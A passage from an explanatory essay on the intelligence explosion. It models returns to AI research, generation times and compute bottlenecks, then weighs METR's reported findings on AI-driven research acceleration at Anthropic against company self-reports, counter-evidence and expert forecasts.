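Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Writers often express this as the returns parameter r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort yields one and a half doublings of efficiency, hence one and a half doublings of the number of AI researchers, and the next round goes faster. If r is 0.67, the workforce grows by less than the effort that went into enlarging it. (Ord himself uses the letter r for the exponent p.)

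The table works through two invented cases, with k at 1 per year, and puts plain exponential growth between them.

| Year | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5, p = 1.2) | Exponential (r = 1, p = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (r = 0.67, p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 7.39 | 5.38 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 20.1 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 54.6 | 18.9 |
| 5 | no value | 148 | 32 |
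| 10 | no value | 22,026 | 243 |

In the right-hand column there is no singularity and no acceleration. The first doubling takes about nine months, and each later one takes 15 percent longer than the one before. Growth is still fast, with efficiency rising 243-fold in ten years. A fixed team of human researchers, starting at the same pace and facing the same β, would have raised it about 26-fold.

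The constant k also matters. If automation made research five times faster at the outset, the right-hand column would reach 32 after one year instead of five. Ord similarly notes that a simple tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if AI never speeds up its own development and the supply of computing power stops growing.

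These models describe growth in efficiency, though, and having 243 times as many researchers is not the same as having one who is 243 times as clever. Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he adds that the intelligence explosion itself remains unmodelled.

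*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to separate efficiency from capability. In its model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and only people can do some of them. Better technology gets more AI work out of each unit of computing power and also shrinks the share of tasks left to people. The second effect matters because extra copies of a program can't help with a task the program can't do. Suppose such tasks take up a tenth of the time in a project whose steps must be done one after another. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only ten times faster.

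### Estimates of the returns

The decline in research productivity that Thorstad cited is a common finding outside AI. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. The economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found the same pattern in every case they examined. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, they compare the growth of some measure, such as crop yields or chip density, with the number of researchers working on it, and infer each researcher's productivity. With this method, however, anything else that holds back growth will also look like a shortage of ideas.

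Growth in the models above can be explosive even when β is above zero, so the useful comparison is between β and λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) surveys methods of estimating such exponents. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu summarise the result by saying that r may exceed 1, though the evidence is imperfect and varies by context.

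The research organisation Forethought has made the best-known case for high returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and accelerate progress through software alone. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, then estimated the size of the effect with a simulation that takes four main inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, the value of r, how far software is from its effective limits, and the losses from running researchers in parallel.

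In their summary, Davidson and Houlden put the chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance for more than ten years at about 20 percent. They describe these figures as guesses. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, which came from both better software and more computing power, so software alone would have to match the combined effect. The figures aren't probabilities that r exceeds 1, because a large initial speed-up could squeeze three years of progress into one even if returns were already declining, and a nearby limit could prevent this even if returns were high.

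The Forethought papers and the academic survey also shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations. Davidson and Houlden say that both Forethought papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu, who co-wrote the survey, and his colleagues. If those estimates are inaccurate, so is much of the case for r above 1.

More recent work is less favourable to an explosion. Noah Smith reports in his newsletter Noahpinion that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement in 2026 and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. This is evidence that the acceleration depended on rising spending, which makes an explosion from software alone less likely. It doesn't rule one out, because ideas can get harder to find while r remains above 1. Rising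 costs may also reflect chip prices and larger training runs.

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He stresses that better data could change the estimate and that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

Naam's second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), examines what happens when many copies of a system work in parallel. He finds that more copies can solve many problems sooner, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If that holds for AI research as a whole, λ is small, and β would have to be even smaller for growth to accelerate. But a research programme consists of many problems, and researchers can work on some of them in parallel, so λ may well be higher for the programme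 than for one hard problem. Developers can also use efficiency gains to make each copy think faster instead of running more copies, which adds no duplicated work.

None of these estimates is precise enough to settle the matter, because small differences near the borderline have large effects. With λ at 0.5 and k at 1, the equation blows up at year 20 if β is 0.45 (r = 1.11) but never does if β is 0.55 (r = 0.91). After one year, efficiency is 2.79 in the first case and 2.65 in the second, a gap of 5 percent that few measurements of AI progress could detect. By year ten, it is about a million in the first case and 3,300 in the second.

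### How long one trip round the loop takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain in software immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease. Accounting for it changes the conditions for a singularity.

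Suppose first that the generation time is fixed. Only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however fast the gains grow. For example, suppose each generation adds the square of the current capability. In the continuous equation, this would make capability infinite in finite time. With fixed generations, capability grows only doubly exponentially, which means that its logarithm grows exponentially and capability itself outgrows any ordinary exponential.

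A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. The speed explosion that Hutter discussed meets the first condition, since its doublings take four years in total. To meet this condition, generation times must fall towards zero quickly. If they shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows slowly but without limit, as in the sum that Yampolskiy used.

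The size of the gains hardly affects whether there is a singularity, meaning that capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord describes a system whose generation time shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n counts the generations, and whose capability A is multiplied by 2^A each generation. It grows extremely fast but never reaches a singularity. A second system gains only 1/n per generation, but its generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01, so its capability does reach infinity in a finite time.

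Here is the first worked case again, in which p is 1.2 and the software level went to infinity at year 5. In the new columns, each generation takes a fixed time, and work proceeds throughout at the pace set by the software available at its start.

| Year | Continuous improvement | Six-month generations | One-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 6.07 | 4.30 |
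| 3 | 97.7 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 72.0 | 26.0 |
| 5 | no value | 372 | 75.9 |
| 10 | no value | about 224 billion | about 306,000 |

With six-month generations, efficiency at the date of the former singularity is 372 times the starting level. Growth is still faster than exponential, and the figure for year 10 is absurd because the last generation would have to be about 45 times as efficient as the one before, whereas the first was 1.5 times as efficient as its predecessor. Ord considers it quite plausible that each generation would improve by a fixed proportion instead. If each six-month generation doubled efficiency, for example, efficiency would grow exponentially, by a factor of four per year.

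Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. A system can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. But the quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so their gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson, who considered systems that keep shortening their own training, did not suggest this could go on indefinitely either.

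He therefore sketches an explosion in phases. Progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, progress settles into a much steeper exponential and later levels off at some ceiling. The steep part could still be far too fast for people to follow.

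Even without delays, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. For example, the equation dA/dt = A × log(A) produces doubly exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord regards the range between exponential growth and a singularity as narrow in continuous models, because slightly stronger or weaker feedback puts growth outside it. When each generation takes time, however, strong feedback normally produces growth within this range.

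A stretch of measurements can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity, because whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise roughly 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every later date. A single change of pace can't settle the question either, such as the finding by the evaluation organisation METR, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ord suggests measuring generation times directly, and perhaps requiring the leading laboratories to report them.

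### Computing power as the scarce input

An AI researcher usually has to test a good idea, and tests use computing power. In the models above, software gains multiply the number of researchers while the supply of chips stays the same. If researchers can achieve little without chips, the loop will peter out even if plenty of ideas remain.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce computing power with more thinking, such as by choosing its experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarcer one caps research output. At σ = 0, extra units of one input are useless without matching units of the other, like left shoes without right ones. The table shows how research output changes with the number of AI researchers if computing power stays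 at 1 and both inputs have equal weight.

| AI researchers | Research output, σ = 0.5 | Research output, σ = 1 | Research output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With σ at 0.5, a million researchers produce only twice as much as one.

Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies and λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of λ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since the same condition would allow human researchers to cause an explosion without AI.

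In the first worked case, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the singularity still occurs only if σ is above 1. With σ at 1 and equal weights, the effective λ falls to 0.3, p falls to 0.9, and efficiency grows about a thousandfold in ten years. With σ at 0.5, it grows at most 133-fold. A fixed human team would achieve 56-fold growth in the same time, so automation still has some benefit even with a severe bottleneck.

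To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) had responded to prices, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have shifted their spending strongly towards it.

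The first specification measures the input as raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. The second measures it as the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing became cheaper. This specification gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which the inputs, like left and right shoes, cannot replace each other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment.

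Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They think the data are better for the first, but if it were correct, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, and it changed it greatly. Both versions rest on a rough assumption. One news report put OpenAI's spending on research computing at a third of its spending on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it in effect holds the number of large experiments constant. Much of the wage data also came from job advertisements and salary websites. Neither number deserves much weight, but the exercise does identify what researchers would need to find out.

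Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck objection in their summary of the paper. They say better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a laboratory could run them progressively faster on the same chips. This is persuasive if useful experiments stay the same size, because a test that needed a thousand chips last year may need a hundred this year, and the laboratory can then run ten at once.

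The reply is much weaker if experiments have to grow in scale with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective power of the largest training run and of the experiments in the same proportion, so the number of experiments at that scale doesn't change. A laboratory could get around this limit only by learning more from small experiments. If AI systems doing research become much better than people at predicting from a small model how a large one will behave, computing power will constrain them less. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* identifies the dependence of software progress on computing power as one of the main points in dispute and calls for experiments to resolve such disagreements.

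*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three inputs besides research labour and experiments that could run short: the computing power needed to run AI researchers, the computing power needed to train their successors, and data. A shortage of any of these can make it harder for a more capable system to produce the next improvement.

A chip shortage also need not be permanent. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. If the software loop is too weak by itself, the three together might still be strong enough. But building a chip factory takes longer than training a model, so relieving the shortage this way would lengthen the generation time.

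### Ceilings

Every version of the equation must eventually fail, because real resources are finite. Jafari and colleagues include the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and practical constraints such as electrical power, cooling and memory bandwidth. A data centre with a fixed power supply can erase only a limited number of bits per second, however good its software is.

The ceilings that matter first are probably lower than that. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power. Training data may also lack some knowledge, particularly what people don't put into words. An explosion could stall at any of these limits, so it needn't end in anything close to perfect reasoning. But a ceiling wouldn't necessarily prevent an explosion. If efficiency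 could never exceed 1,000 times its starting level, growth in the first worked case would still closely follow the uncapped curve for much of the way, and that curve reaches 1,000 in under four years.

On some measures of capability, an infinite score is unremarkable. Suppose a system's score is the average number of tasks it completes before making a mistake. The score is about 100 at 99 percent reliability, about 1,000 at 99.9 percent, and infinite at 100 percent, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

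## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

In an intelligence explosion, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research keeps growing. An AI company that doubles its pace of progress by using its own models has not necessarily started one, because the pace might double once and stay there, as it could with any good new tool.

The two cases look the same in the first year. The invented figures below show how much progress a company makes each year, measured in years of progress at its old pace.

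| Year | The speed-up stays the same | The speed-up doubles every year | The speed-up fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 1.06 |
| Five-year total | 10 | 62 | 6.9 |

First-year results would not distinguish these companies. By the fifth year, the company in the middle column does what used to be a year's work in less than twelve days, while the one on the right has almost returned to its old pace.

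The middle column could also reflect the company's continued buying of chips and hiring of people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases in which AI systems can accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Its definition also separates acceleration from automation, which some writers have conflated, since a company could hand all its research to AI and still make slower progress if the returns were too low.

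### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from the evaluation organisation METR. Its staff examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They had expected to find little acceleration. METR reasons that returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably to produce a marked acceleration.

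The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the list of what Anthropic let them see. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, records of gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

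The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research institute Epoch AI devised the index to combine a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the recent evidence comes from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data included three such models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that these models explain why METR's figure of 1.9 exceeds the 1.7 in Anthropic's own system card (a technical and safety document) for a model called Haiku 5.5. A card published some weeks earlier had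 given a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi notes. These figures can't establish that the speed-up is growing month by month, because the 1.5 is a minimum and the later two are averages over the whole period since October 2025, with more models added.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic's compute was growing both before and after October 2025, and that growth presumably produced some of its progress in both periods. The finding therefore doesn't show how fast the company would progress with a fixed supply of chips, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without additional chips.

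The tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra year of progress. Without AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast.

The public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez goes through the rest. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. Researchers in several areas said AI had sped up their work considerably, and one said colleagues were finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude", Anthropic's AI model, and see which worked. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became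 able to write code for hours unaided.

The match in timing is weaker evidence of AI's contribution than it looks, because METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and these may have helped start the acceleration. The better argument is that the fast pace continued for a year while Anthropic's use of AI grew, but outsiders can't check how well other explanations fit that year.

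Anthropic's staff still do the research, mostly with AI as an assistant. The people METR interviewed said this assistance mattered more than the models' autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

There is less evidence on whether the loop will strengthen. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its staff were not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they got more detailed information, and thezvi points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. An explosion also requires more than continued progress, since all three companies in the table keep progressing, including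 the one whose speed-up fades.

### How firm the doubling is

The biggest difficulty is that outsiders cannot see much of the important evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and did so for most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should have to on a question this important.

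ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable if the details are as useful as he suggests, but outsiders can't assess that either. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would in the coming weeks release its own analysis of its pace.

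As for METR's independence, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic invited the investigation shortly before selling shares to the public. It isn't obvious which finding the company would have wanted, since fast progress may attract investors but also brings it closer to costly safety commitments.

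Several ranges describe the uncertainty in the estimated speed-up, and they measure different things. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 allows for statistical noise in one way of analysing the scores. The range from 1.3 to 3 is the investigators' judgement of which values would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a third range, from 1.1 to 2.9, which comes from analysing the benchmarks in different ways. A speed-up of 1.1 would matter little, but Rodriguez says that almost every version of the analysis came out at around two.

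The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump lowers the estimated speed-up to about 1.4. This can be consistent with the finding about compute, because a company can increase its computing power steadily over several years but use it in a few large runs. If one of those runs falls within a short measurement period, the fitted line will be too steep.

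Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic left in, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Rodriguez adds that the hidden evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. The reply explains why METR kept its estimate, but it does not give anyone else a way to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

The speed-up also falls to 1.4 in a separate comparison that includes models from other companies, according to Lorica. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. Rodriguez reports another possibility that METR raised, that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. She also writes that the economist Karthik Tadepalli ran a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced by it.

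The estimated speed-up depends as much on the baseline as on the recent scores. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25 percent faster than measured, for example, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5.

Finally, the index measures well-specified tasks whose answers a program can check. Companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on choosing a research question or noticing that an experiment is misconceived, so a doubling on the index could come with a much smaller gain in messier work. Benchmarks can also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that improvement in scores on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even while AI has been helping to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

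Together, these objections make a speed-up of 1.4 about as easy to defend from the public evidence as one of 1.9. They give much less support to the view that there has been no speed-up.

### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers can see far more of AI's effect on their research than outsiders can, but they choose what to measure and publish. All the figures in this part are self-reported.

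In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. The company noted that it used its own models to make these ratings. Rodriguez points out that people still supervise the work Claude leads.

The 26 percent of the work that Claude leads is too small a share to explain a doubling of speed. If that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 percent of the former time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Most of a doubling would have to come from help with tasks that people still lead, which fits what the staff told METR. This calculation assumes that the 26 percent measures working time and that the tasks are done one after another, and neither is certain.

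Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company in the same proportion. For example, an engineer who writes a test program in an hour instead of a day and a half may still wait a week for the experiment to run.

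METR (2026) had already made this complaint in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk. There were problems with the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the report did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. The later investigation suggests that METR was right to object.

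Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold based on the same measurement. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes it as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August the company said progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data, which is below two by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL quotes METR as also saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

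On 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. According to the explanation Zinner quotes, the company based this decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast and shouldn't be counted as a second measurement confirming METR's.

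It also matters whether the threshold counts the whole acceleration or only AI's part in it. METR's central estimates are about 2 for the whole and about 1.7 for AI's part, but the uncertainty is wide enough that either could be above or below the threshold.

OpenAI uses a different measure, the kind of research task a system can do. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article by Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. Such an intern could save researchers a good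 deal of time, but meeting OpenAI's definition doesn't show how much faster the company progresses as a result. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards that goal.

Neither company claims that its systems can do without people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sceptical of the company's motives.

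### The evidence against a strong feedback loop

Before November 2026, most of the public evidence pointed to fast but steady progress. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update on the public version of the index, which used data up to 1 September, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of the whole industry in late 2025, the score's growth would probably have sped up more than this.

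METR's report answers part of this. The steepest part of Anthropic's curve depends on unreleased models, which are missing from the public index. thezvi concedes that, looking only at released models, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The public index also follows the best model from any company, so it can miss a speed-up at a company behind the leader. If the leading score rises by 15 points a year and a trailing company goes from gaining 8 points a year to gaining 15, that company has almost doubled its pace, but the frontier has not sped up.

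That would be good news for the company but poor evidence of an approaching explosion, because catching up is easier than pulling ahead. To tell which is happening, we would need to know whether Anthropic's newest models raise the public line once it releases them. We would also need to know whether METR would find the same thing at OpenAI or Google, since an investigation of one company can't settle what is happening in the industry.

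Epoch's index has also changed pace before. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before it. This near-doubling came well before Claude could write code unaided for hours. The pace then stayed roughly level for the next two years, much as in the left-hand column of the table. So the pace can nearly double once without accelerating further, although the cause this time may be different.

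Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* appeared in September 2026, two months before METR's report. Naam estimated that the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's findings weaken the case that nothing has accelerated. They don't contradict Naam's estimate, because a doubled pace measures how much AI is helping now, while Naam estimated how much each improvement adds to the next.

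*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and co-authors, similarly judges that the feedback is not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. It also predates the November report, since METR published a note by Cunningham and Parker Whitfill on the paper's findings in July. So this doubt comes from people close to the organisation that later reported the doubling. The two views are consistent, because AI can double the pace of a company that keeps adding chips even if the gains from AI alone would fade once the chips stopped coming. Testing this would require knowing how the speed-up changed as the models improved, with the other inputs held fixed, in order to estimate the returns parameter described in the previous section. A single ratio of growth rates or a share of automated work is not enough to estimate it.

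In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied parts of research that benchmarks leave out. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

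The study appeared in July, so its agents used older models than those behind Anthropic's latest scores, and two cases are too few to give a success rate. METR's report doesn't overturn the study's findings. Agents that can do the engineering but not produce acceptable research would help researchers but be poor replacements for them, which is close to what Anthropic's staff described. Such agents could still double a company's pace if engineering had taken up most of its researchers' time. But the tasks left to people would then limit the speed-up until the models also learned judgement.

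### What forecasters expect

Many people who follow AI closely changed their forecasts after the November report. thezvi recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and the report has made him think superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were both reacting to the same report, much of which is hidden, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in it.

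Another forecast, by Benjamin Todd and quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on research automation. It has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. Those figures only began to rise above zero in 2026, and the hardest tasks will probably be automated last, so the rise from 1 to 26 percent may be a poor guide to the rise from 75 to 100. Rodriguez describes the possibility that the speed-up itself keeps growing, so that two years of progress takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The middle column of the table shows this pattern, but one year of doubled progress is not yet evidence for it.

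She also compares the finding with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures, in which a speed-up of this size arrives only in early 2027. By that comparison, the real speed-up came a few months early. In the scenario's darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027. The early speed-up is some evidence for the scenario's account of AI-assisted research, but the later milestones depend on feedback strong enough to keep research accelerating.

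The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with good track records, published far longer timelines in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined demandingly as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters.

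People often quote the year 2050 without its condition. Combining that date with the 80 percent gives a roughly 40 percent chance by 2050, although multiplying two survey medians is only a rough guide.

These forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. A company could automate most of its AI research with systems that would make mediocre lawyers or therapists, and so meet Todd's milestone long before the panel's. But the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve, because Shlegeris gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and superintelligence would presumably exceed the panel's standard too.

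The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the METR investigation began, so its forecasts do not address the doubling. The institute said in a separate 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

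## Whether the change would be sudden

A forecast of when AI will outperform people doesn't specify how abruptly it will happen. One new system might be far better than anything before it, or progress might follow a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper. A jump could come without warning. People could see a smooth rise coming by watching the trend, though they might not have time to do much about it.

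### Jumps and steep climbs

A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which a research group wrote for its study of past technologies, measures the size of a discontinuity in years:

size = (new value − last value) / earlier rate per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or a hundred years of progress at the old rate. The gain took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with logarithms. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. If a measure makes no progress for a century and then gains a century's worth at once, the discontinuity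 is zero, because the new value is back on the trend.

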